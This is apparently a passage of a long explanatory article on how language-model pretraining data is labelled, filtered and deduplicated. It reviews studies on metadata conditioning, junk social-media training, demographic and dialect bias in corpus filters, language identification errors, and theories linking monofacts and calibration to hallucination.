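$$P(\text{word}) = w\,P_{\text{Wikipedia}}(\text{word}) + (1 - w)\,P_{\text{Reddit}}(\text{word})$$

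Suppose "Canberra" follows "The capital of Australia is" 95% of the time on Wikipedia and 60% of the time on Reddit, where some posts are jokes. If the text so far is equally likely to have come from either site, the best prediction for "Canberra" is the average, 77.5%. A label that names Wikipedia as the source raises it to 95%.

Developers who filter a corpus have to decide before training which pages are useful. If they label the pages instead, they can leave them in the corpus and let the model learn how to treat them. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested labelling each page with the name of its website, which every crawl already records.

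### Web addresses as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues tried this on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). For the first 90% of training, they put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page's text. The name did not count towards the loss, so the model could use it but did not learn to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the finished model would also work without them.

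A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 after ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The method also raised average scores when models were trained on three different web corpora, and for models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

Scores fell on three of the ten tests, and half of the average gain came from a 5.2-point rise on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. Perplexity on new text was no better than after ordinary training. The team trained each model only once, but gains were similar across model sizes and corpora, so luck is unlikely to explain them all.

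Gao and colleagues then changed the labels to find out what made them work:

| Label before each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Site name (en.wikipedia.org) | 56.7 |
| Random string, the same for every page from a site | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Ending only (org) | 56.2 |
| Site name, with no unlabelled text at the end of training | 50.3 |

Random strings worked as well as real names like "wikipedia", so the labels only had to mark which pages belonged together. Topic labels worked almost as well, but writing them took about as much computing time as training the model. The main danger, shown in the last row, is that a model always trained with labels does much worse without them.

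The labels also give users some control over the finished model. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before questions from a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9, compared with 53.6 when they used the address of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts.

### When labels fail to help

Labelling a text's source can stop a model from learning to recognise that source without the label. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) showed this with artificial languages. The text came from 32 possible grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules, and the labels revealed some or all of those choices. For models trained with labels, half of the training sequences had none. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether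 it finished the sequence grammatically.

| Choices revealed by the label in training | Correct after 5 tokens | Correct after 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 82% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 83% |

With a 25-token opening, the models trained with labels did at least as well as the model trained without them. With only five tokens, they failed almost completely because they could not work out which rules applied. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by looking for signs of the grammar in the models' internal activity. After short openings, these signs were much weaker in the models trained with more detailed labels.

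Results on web text show a milder version of the same pattern. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. For one model, they put each page's full address before 90% of the text. When test questions came with five solved examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 and the ordinary model 46.7. The model trained with addresses also matched the ordinary model's final score after only 60 billion tokens. Without the examples, the two were almost equal, at 46.9 and 46.7.

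The team also tried the method of Gao and colleagues and found no gain, with an average of 46.7 on the five-example tests. They suggest that differences in corpus, model and test software may explain this. Broad topic labels and quality scores from 3 to 5 did not help either.

Finer labels improved results in a follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). It tested quality scores with ten times as many steps, and free-form topic descriptions written by a language model. Each raised the average score to 47.3, compared with 47.7 for full addresses. Using addresses and fine quality scores together removed the benefit by the end of training. The smaller gains are uncertain because the paper averages three runs for each method that beat ordinary training but gives a single result for ordinary training itself.

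The follow-up also gives a reason not to judge labels by training loss. The end of an address often works like a title, so a model can predict some of a page's words by copying them from the address. Labels containing only "https://" lowered training loss almost as much as full addresses did, but they didn't improve test results.

Some developers already use labels in pretraining. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes labels that give each document's type, language, subject area and source. *KoCo* (2026) adds information about a text's nature as well as its source, and reports that models trained from scratch learn roughly 30% faster. It presents this as an alternative to the usual choice between keeping and discarding a page.

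It is still unclear whether labels could replace filtering. Gao and colleagues found that labels helped even on C4 and RefinedWeb, which were not filtered with a quality classifier. But in all these experiments on web pages, labels improved training on text that developers had already cleaned, which is much easier than making raw crawl text safe to learn from.

### Short, popular posts

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied junk in a different setting, by further training four finished assistant models on Twitter posts. The researchers trained each version on about 1.2 million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels, in three passes. They then briefly instruction-tuned it, because the extra training had damaged its ability to follow instructions.

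The study defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts had no more than 30 tokens and a popularity count above 500, while comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and a popularity count of zero. Under the second, a GPT model sorted posts by content, labelling conspiracy theories, clickbait, advertising and boasts about glamorous lives as junk, and accurate or thoughtful posts as high quality.

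The largest effects were in Llama 3 8B under the first definition. As the share of junk rose from none to all, accuracy on difficult school science questions fell from 72.1% to 57.2% when the model had to reason step by step. The score for picking out the most common words in a long text fell from 83.7 to 52.3. Reasoning accuracy fell gradually, to 71.2% at 20% junk, 69.3% at 50% and 64.1% at 80%, so a single bad training run is unlikely to have produced the result.

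The other models lost less. The table shows accuracy on the same science questions.

| Model | Before | Long, unpopular posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Junk by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 89.7 |

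Posts classed as junk by their content had weaker and less consistent effects. Llama 3's reasoning score fell only when such posts made up all of the training text. With 80% junk, the score was 77.6, slightly higher than with none. A developer who mixed such posts with even a modest amount of better text might therefore see no loss of reasoning.

### Is popularity itself harmful?

Training on very short posts could teach a model to give very short answers. The Llama 3 model trained on short, popular posts gave many of its wrong answers without any reasoning. Xing and colleagues separated length from popularity by selecting posts on one feature at a time. Training on short posts instead of long ones lowered the science score by 10.0 points, and training on popular posts instead of unpopular ones lowered it by 16.6. Length had a larger effect than popularity on tasks with long texts.

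Popularity is not part of a post's text, so the text of popular posts must differ in some way that does more harm. Duplicates cannot be the reason, since exact copies made up 5.1% of the short, popular posts and 14.1% of the comparison posts. These junk posts were angrier, more negative and more often about the writer, but the team did not test which of these differences mattered. Subject matter could also play a part.

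Two further comparisons show how much of the damage came from the extra training itself. Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the same amount of ordinary web text from C4, and on posts chosen at random:

| Further training | Step-by-step science questions | Long-text tasks | Risk score for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
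| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages from C4 lowered the science score by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20-point drop from training on short, popular posts. The C4 pages did as much harm on this test as random posts. The evidence that the posts are especially harmful is stronger for long texts, because C4 did little damage there.

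### Safety and personality scores

The comparison data also weakens the claims about conduct. Llama 3's risk score for harmful requests (higher is worse) rose from 61.4 to 84.4 after training on content junk, and almost as much, to 83.8, after training on posts that the GPT model had labelled high quality. Further training of many kinds can weaken a model's safety training, so a rise alone is weak evidence that junk caused it.

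Xing and colleagues also scored the models' personality traits using multiple-choice questions about how to act in everyday situations. The scores are weak evidence that junk gives models a worse character, because they changed erratically. Llama 3's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on short, popular posts, but training on long, unpopular posts also raised it, to 39.7. With content junk, the score was 46.1 when all the posts were junk, 9.3 when 80% were, and 25.8 when none were. Qwen 3 4B's score fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after training on short, popular posts.

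### Attempts to undo the damage

The team tried to repair the Llama 3 model trained on short, popular posts by having it criticise and revise its own answers, but it made more errors. Criticism from a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, brought the rate of skipped reasoning back to about the original level after six rounds, though some of the improvement came from GPT-4o mini's knowledge.

More training only partly restored the model's scores. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and separately trained the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. Instruction tuning worked better, but even the best results were 17.3 points below the original model's on the science questions and 9 points below on long texts. C4 was an unpromising remedy because training on it had lowered the original model's reasoning score.

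The team concludes that the damage is deep. But the original model had been through Meta's much more extensive post-training, and 50,000 general examples may be too few to repair the disruption that any further training would cause. Some of the lasting damage still seems specific to the junk, because the model trained on long, unpopular posts ended only 5.1 points below the original on the science questions after just 5,000 examples.

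The results also depend on the learning rate, which sets how much each post changes the model. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap in long-text scores between models trained on junk posts and those trained on comparison posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the usual rate, even the comparison posts reduced the long-text score to 40.3.

In pretraining, such posts would be scattered among trillions of other tokens, and all of the model's post-training would come afterwards. Xing and colleagues say they did not intend to imitate these conditions. Their experiment is more relevant to a company that updates a finished model with new social media text than to one deciding what to remove from Common Crawl.

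## Whose writing and which topics do filters remove?

Filters remove some people's writing, and some subjects, far more often than others. A list of banned words can delete medical advice along with pornography. A program that checks for English can mistake a dialect for a foreign language, and a quality classifier can give a page a low score because it doesn't read like Wikipedia or a newspaper. Several audits have measured these effects on training data, but there is much less evidence about how they affect the finished model.

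### What C4's word list removed

C4's builders deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words. The list, which includes "sex", began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The deleted pages were therefore more than three times as long as the others on average, as one would expect, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

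The team sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. An ordinary-looking group can still contain abusive pages, so the other 69% were not necessarily inoffensive.

Dodge and colleagues also searched for words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were most strongly associated with deletion. When the team read a sample of 50 deleted pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. The samples are small, but they suggest that the list mostly removed the kind of page it was meant to remove, along with a good deal of ordinary discussion.

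The best-known result concerns dialect. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). The model was trained on tweets and on census data for the places they came from.

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share deleted by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
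| Other | 7.2% |

Later work casts doubt on how many of these pages were really in African American English. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of the dialect read 1,054 texts the same model had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the 42% was therefore probably keyword spam, which developers would want to delete.

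The list still seems to affect the real dialect. Deas and colleagues used a separate program to look for grammatical features and found that all the features they measured became rarer after the list was applied to C4. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and became much less common afterward.

However, the list explains little of the dialect's scarcity in C4. Deas and colleagues counted about 447,000 pages in African American English without the list and 281,000 with it. Even the larger number is only 0.11% of the corpus, which means the dialect was rare among the crawled pages that passed C4's other filters.

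### A preference for professional writing

A quality classifier can score some groups' writing higher than others', even though it has no list of forbidden words. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* tested its rebuilt version of GPT-3's filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. These articles are useful because they are all of one general kind, while the schools differ widely in wealth and location.

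Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher than food articles. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

The researchers then compared the average scores of 968 schools with data about their areas. Larger schools scored higher, as did schools in areas that were more urban, had more college graduates or had more expensive homes. Each effect was modest, but they add up. For example, one hypothetical public school is in an entirely urban county and another is in an entirely rural one. The urban school has eight times as many students, and homes in its area cost four times as much. In its area, 60% of adults have degrees, compared with 20% in the rural school's area. The fitted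 model predicts an average score about 13 points higher for the urban school.

A gap of that size can matter with a strict filter. Under the random rule Gao studied, with α set to 8, an article scoring 0.60 has a 6.8% chance of staying in the corpus, and one scoring 0.47 has a 3.3% chance.

These factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural schools still score well. The comparison also did not adjust for the subject or length of the articles. Schools in richer areas may publish longer articles, or more articles about national politics. The filter would then be responding to length and subject, but it would still remove more of the writing by students at poorer schools.

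The filter's scores mostly did not track other kinds of quality, which makes this preference harder to defend. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets had similar scores, presumably because both are written in the style of news. Across 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more to the scores, and essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored highest by a wide margin. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and also lower than fan fiction.

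### Jewellers, home inspectors and composers

*AboutMe* examined a much wider range of writers, using 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. It identified the owners' interests, occupations and countries from those pages, then ran ten filters on one other page from each site. For most filters, it simulated deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. If a filter's scores were unrelated to topic, that filter would delete about 10% of the pages on every topic.

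| Filter | Topic deleted most often | Occupation deleted most often |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier like GPT-3's | homes, 21% | home inspector, 33% |
| Classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | real estate, 20% | home inspector, 31% |
| Classifier trained on pages cited by Wikipedia | blogs, 21% | quilter, 25% |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | cleaning services, 22% | wedding planner, 21% |
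| Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia | women's fashion, 24% | jewellery designer, 17% |
| Gopher's rules, with their own thresholds | women's fashion, 47% | jewellery designer, 42% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because Gopher's rules deleted more than a quarter of all pages. They deleted only 16% of pages by counsellors.

Among these trades, jewellers do badly because their websites are mostly photographs. Once an extractor has removed those, the remaining text may consist of product names, sizes and prices, and a language model would learn little from it. A home inspector's website may explain how to spot damp or bad wiring, but the classifiers probably mark it down because such subjects are rare in their examples of good text.

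The filters gave different results for many pages. If set to keep only the top tenth of pages, the Wikipedia classifier would keep 26% of those about research and universities, a higher share than for any other topic. Yet CLD2, a program that identifies languages, removed such pages more often than average. Even the two filters built from Wikipedia ranked topics differently, with a correlation of 0.38. A site's chance of survival therefore depends on which filter a developer chooses, and a pipeline that applies several in a row will remove any page that fails one of them.

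The filters did not always favour powerful groups. Individuals' pages survived more often than organisations' pages under nearly all the filters, even within the same topic. The researchers had expected the opposite, since many organisations can pay for editors. A country's economic output was not significantly related to the filter scores of its pages. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored higher with the quality classifiers, but the effect was small.

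More recent classifiers seem to remove a disproportionate share of text in informal dialect. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on web pages that their dialect model assigned with high confidence to African American English or to mainstream white English. Thirteen were more likely to keep the white English pages. Length may explain part of this, because the white English pages were about 50% longer on average and many filters are more likely to keep long pages.

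The same study found that pages in African American English made up about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb but only 0.0009% of its strictly filtered educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtyfold fall in their share. Because the dialect model is often wrong, much of what disappeared may have been lyrics and keyword lists. But a filter that selects educational text will also discard most everyday conversation, in any dialect.

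Deas and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 filters favored transcripts of natural speech in the dialect over tweets and song lyrics. The web has few such transcripts, so changing the filters alone would not give a model many good examples.

### When English doesn't look English enough

The programs that check a page's language learn from labelled text and do worse on spelling and grammar missing from that text. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) reports that standard tools labelled African Americans' tweets as non-English more often than white users' tweets. A web page gives these programs more text than a tweet does, so the gap may be smaller in a web corpus. It also depends on how confident the program must be to keep a page. C4's builders required a 99% probability of English and RefinedWeb's required only 65%, though they used different programs.

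In the AboutMe data, the language identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because many of the Eastern Asian sites sold industrial equipment, a topic that got low English scores everywhere. But Asian sites still had the lowest English scores after the researchers adjusted for topic and length.

They found two other causes. The programs sometimes misclassified English paragraphs full of local names, and some pages were in two languages. If a Taipei hotel's page describes its rooms in English and then in Chinese, a filter may remove both versions from an English corpus, even though the English half is good. The study probably understates the problem because it left out every page that had already scored below 0.5 for English.

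For smaller languages, the errors start with identifying the language. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identification programs on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers. Each program's score, from 0 to 100, combines how much of a language's text it finds with how often it is right when it names that language. Averaged over the languages each program claims to cover, the scores ranged from 43.5 to 79.3. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, scored 68.6, compared with 96.5 on a standard test of clean, professionally translated sentences, though that test covers a different set of languages.

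The true scores on web text may be even lower. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to use existing programs to find text for the volunteers to label, so text that those programs always miss never entered the test. But some of the apparent errors are matters of definition. The volunteers disagreed most often about whether to label a line as Arabic in general or as a particular variety, such as Egyptian.

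*AfroScope* (2026) explains that when a language identification program does not support a language, text in that language either disappears or ends up in another language's corpus. A mislabelled text can therefore be missing from one corpus and contaminate another. Errors are common between closely related languages. *CHALIS* (2026) notes that programs often mistake a smaller language for its better-known relative, and gives the example of "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. *KréyoLID* (2025) describes similar trouble with the French-based creoles, which have about 15 million speakers in total.

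Language checks can also distort which topics a corpus covers. For many small languages, the only text available for training an identifier is religious, often a translation of the Bible. The identifier then recognises the language more easily in scripture than in a recipe or a football report. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that GlotLID has this bias on web data. A model trained on the resulting corpus could learn the language mainly from religious text.

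Using a large language model to identify languages doesn't obviously help. In a test on African languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6, although GlotLID had an advantage because part of the test came from Bibles.

### Filters against abuse

Some filters target hateful or sexual text directly. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training data and found that developers used word lists, toxicity classifiers, website blocklists and human review to filter such text. Many recent reports describe their filters only vaguely, and some, such as DeepSeek-V3's, mention no such filter.

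The two researchers then tested seven filters on English pages from Common Crawl. They found the names of well-known people, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. "Postcolonial" in the table includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
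| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters make women less visible in training data. From their figures, C4's word list did lower women's share of mentions, but only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality classifier based on Reddit links raised it to 24.7%, a much larger change. They set this increase aside because quality classifiers don't reliably remove harmful text, which is true, but the classifier still changes who is mentioned in the remaining text.

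It is also doubtful that every lost mention harms women. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor. Deleting pornographic pages reduces the number of women in a corpus, but it also reduces the share of them who are portrayed as sexual objects. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that such removals are not necessarily bad.

Quality classifiers are a poor substitute for harm filters. A classifier based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all the sentences and around 90% of those that a harm filter had flagged. One based on Reddit links kept 55% of all the sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both classifiers therefore slightly raised the proportion of flagged sentences in the text.

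In a follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps between groups. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences that mention women, 47.3% of those that mention men, and 99.3% of those that mention Central Americans.

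These figures cover only sentences that at least one of four filters flagged. They show that when a sentence about transgender people is flagged, the word list is usually one of the filters that flagged it. They don't mean that the list would delete three quarters of everything written about transgender people. The figure for Central Americans is so high that a batch of similar adult pages could explain it.

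Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to decide which of 500 sentences to remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier flagged describes how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The percentage is not very reliable, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and only two students judged them.

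In 41 cases, an annotator wanted a sentence removed because it presented sex workers as goods for sale, but in 22 cases, an annotator wanted a similar sentence kept because removing it would make sex workers invisible. Improving the classifier would not resolve this disagreement, because the developer first has to decide which harm matters more.

Deas and colleagues found similar evidence for African American English. C4's word list removed many texts that their annotators considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce. Of the texts that remained, about a quarter still seemed stereotyped, and half of those with features of the dialect didn't read as if a native speaker had written them; some were companies' marketing posts. The removals support the argument that deleting text can protect a group from caricature. But the annotators agreed on which texts were stereotyped no more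 often than they would have by chance, so it is hard to say how well the list protects against it.

### From missing text to model behaviour

Dodge and colleagues say that removing text from and about minorities directly causes models to perform poorly on it. This is plausible, because a model's loss on any kind of text usually falls as it sees more of it. But their study did not train a model with and without the word list, and the audits of schools, websites and harm filters did not make this kind of comparison either. Restoring the African American English that the list deleted might also make little difference, because the dialect makes up only 0.11% of the corpus.

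A model could understand a dialect perfectly and still be prejudiced against its speakers, or be trained on little text about a group and show no bias for or against it. Dodge and colleagues looked for a link between prejudice and training data using UnifiedQA, a question-answering model originally trained on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions about pairs of people from different ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver, without giving it enough information to answer. The groups its answers favoured most included people described as Jewish, and the groups they favoured least included people described as Arab.

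C4 has a similar pattern. Among words with a positive or negative tone, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" and 65.7% in paragraphs that mention "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's New York Times articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles, so a filter that changes the mix of sources could widen or narrow it. Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that the text caused UnifiedQA's answers. The model's further training on question-answering data is another possible source.

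Experiments that train models on different data have found both benefits and harms from filtering. According to the two audits of harm filters, Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models less likely to produce unsafe text, but worse at recognising toxicity and at general benchmarks. Such filtering could both help and harm a group that receives a lot of abuse, since a model that is worse at recognising abuse is less useful for moderating it. Stranisci and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2021) in which filtering out text with identity terms made a model perform worse for the communities those terms refer to.

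Strict filtering can improve a model overall in languages other than English. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) continued training Llama 2 7B on filtered and unfiltered Romanian web text, and the filtered text gave a better average score. That average would not show whether the model had become worse at regional speech or at subjects the filter tended to remove.

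A developer who wants to serve a dialect's speakers well has to decide whether a model should write in the dialect or only understand it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users may still want a chatbot to understand them when they write in their own dialect, which requires training the model on text in that dialect.

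## Do deduplication and filtering make a model more truthful or better calibrated?

There is little evidence that deduplication or filtering makes models more truthful in general. Deduplication weakens the influence of widely copied claims, whether they are true or false, and in one family of models it shifted their knowledge towards older versions of Wikipedia. A filter that selected educational text raised small models' science scores, but on another group of tests its effects reversed between two model sizes. Theory and some small experiments suggest that repeating facts in the training data can reduce false statements, but that it also makes the model overconfident.

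### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if the model does not represent it as false. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1911, but four out of five web pages about it mistakenly say 1901. A model trained on those pages may give 1901 a probability of 80%. If it answers "1901", the answer is untrue but honest. The model is calibrated about text, because the 80% matches how often web pages give that year, but the 80% is a bad estimate of when the bridge opened. If a model represents 1911 as correct but answers "1901" to please a user, it is dishonest. A model with no information about the bridge might spread its probability evenly over a hundred years. It would be right only about 1% of the time, but it would be well calibrated because its probabilities imply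 that rate.

Studies of training data usually measure either truthfulness, as accuracy on a set of questions, or some form of calibration. To test honesty, researchers would also have to measure what the model represents as true, which none of the experiments below did.

### Why a calibrated model makes things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a well-calibrated model will hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements, about some facts even if everything in its training data is true. The result applies to arbitrary facts that no rule predicts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, but not to arithmetic, since a model can work out a sum it has never seen.

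A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training statements. For example, 1,000 statements might consist of 300 facts stated once and 70 facts stated ten times each. The monofact rate is then 30%, although monofacts make up 81% of the distinct facts.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much a random sample is missing from the share of items that appear in it only once. If that share is 30%, about 30% of further draws will be items that are not in the sample. A calibrated model trained on such a sample therefore gives about 30% of its probability to statements outside its training data. Some of these are true, but the model cannot distinguish them from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of the 30% goes to false statements.

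With a probability of at least 99%, the hallucination rate h satisfies

$$h \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

F is the number of true facts of the kind in question, H is the number of possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, averaged over statements that the model considers equally likely.

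If the monofact rate is 30%, miscalibration is 0.05, and there are 100 million documents and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms of the bound total only 0.001. The model must then hallucinate in at least 24.9% of the statements of this kind that it generates. A model that only recites its training data never hallucinates, but it gives no probability to facts missing from that data, which should get about 30%. Its miscalibration is therefore about 0.30, and the minimum hallucination rate falls to zero.

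The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all documents are true, and that they are independent random draws from one source. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt, and that all statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true. Real corpora contain errors, which should make hallucination more common than the formula suggests. But models can often do better than chance on facts they have not seen, for instance by guessing that someone with a Finnish surname was born in Finland.

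Kalai and Vempala expect high monofact rates (many facts that appear only once in the training data) for trivia such as people's lunches, but not for journal articles, whose titles appear on CVs and in several indexes. Yet models became notorious for inventing references, so these errors must have another cause, such as limited model capacity.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that a "fact" in this theory is any statement that the source can produce. If the source is a conspiracy forum, its conspiracy theories count as facts. They also show that, under similar assumptions, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. To hallucinate less, it has to generate fewer new statements.

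### From missing facts to other errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors of every kind. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training source and half are random errors. The model accepts an item if the probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the model misjudges a share m of the items, its error rate when it generates text is at least

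$$2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the model's miscalibration at that one threshold.

In the proof, if the model accepts a tenth of all possible errors, each has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the model generates those errors more than a tenth of the time. If it rejects a tenth of the valid statements, calibration requires about a tenth of its output to fall below the threshold too. Nearly all of that output is false, because the valid statements below the threshold have very little total probability. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half the test.

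When birthdays are missing from the data, a calibrated model gives all 365 dates the same probability, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right ones, and gets half the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, the same as for guessing birthdays at random.

For arbitrary facts, the new theory again ties errors to the monofact rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The new version allows for prompts and for training examples that answer "I don't know". It also works for birthdays, while the older formula does not. The older formula subtracts 300F/H from the monofact rate, and with 364 wrong dates for every right one, that term is 0.82, larger than almost any monofact rate.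 The corresponding term in the new version is about 0.005.

Pretraining tends to produce the calibration that the theory requires. If a model gave its likelier statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would lower its loss, and training usually finds such simple improvements. Post-training can undo this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so they argue that developers encourage guessing by optimising for benchmarks. A system could avoid hallucination by answering only from a database and saying "I don't know" otherwise. The effect of pretraining data on a chatbot's truthfulness therefore depends partly on what its developers do after pretraining.

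### Fewer false statements through overconfidence

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with word-pair models, which choose each item using only the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The models can invent a record by moving from an actor to a co-star and then to a film that only the co-star was in. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%.

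The researchers then gave some records extra weight by counting their word pairs twice. In a test with 5,000 training records, doing this for 312 of them (about 6%) halved hallucination in some cases. Doubling every record had no effect because the relative frequencies stayed the same.

They also fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies. One of these was T5-Small, trained on data with a monofact rate of 28%. Two thirds of the way through training, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate in freely generated biographies fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly where it was before the repeats began, whereas without them it kept improving.

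The 40% figure does not apply to the two GPT-2 models in the study, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples late in training made them hallucinate more, while repeating examples at the start reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%. Doing both made little difference in any of the study's models.

Miao and Kearns attribute the reduction in hallucination to overconfidence. Suppose a model draws 70% of its statements from facts it has learned well and 30% from a region where it cannot tell true from false. Nearly all the statements from that region are false. Repeating some examples might change the split to 82% and 18%. Hallucination then falls by 40%, although the model has learned no new facts. It is also worse calibrated, because it now produces familiar statements more often than they occur in the original data. It may also bring up the repeated facts where they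 don't belong.

The researchers describe the monofact rate as unchanged because they calculate it from the original data. If the extra copies are included, repeating a random 5% of 10,000 examples ten times lowers the rate from 27.7% to about 18%. The intervention can therefore be described either as adding miscalibration or as reducing the share of monofacts in the data used for training.

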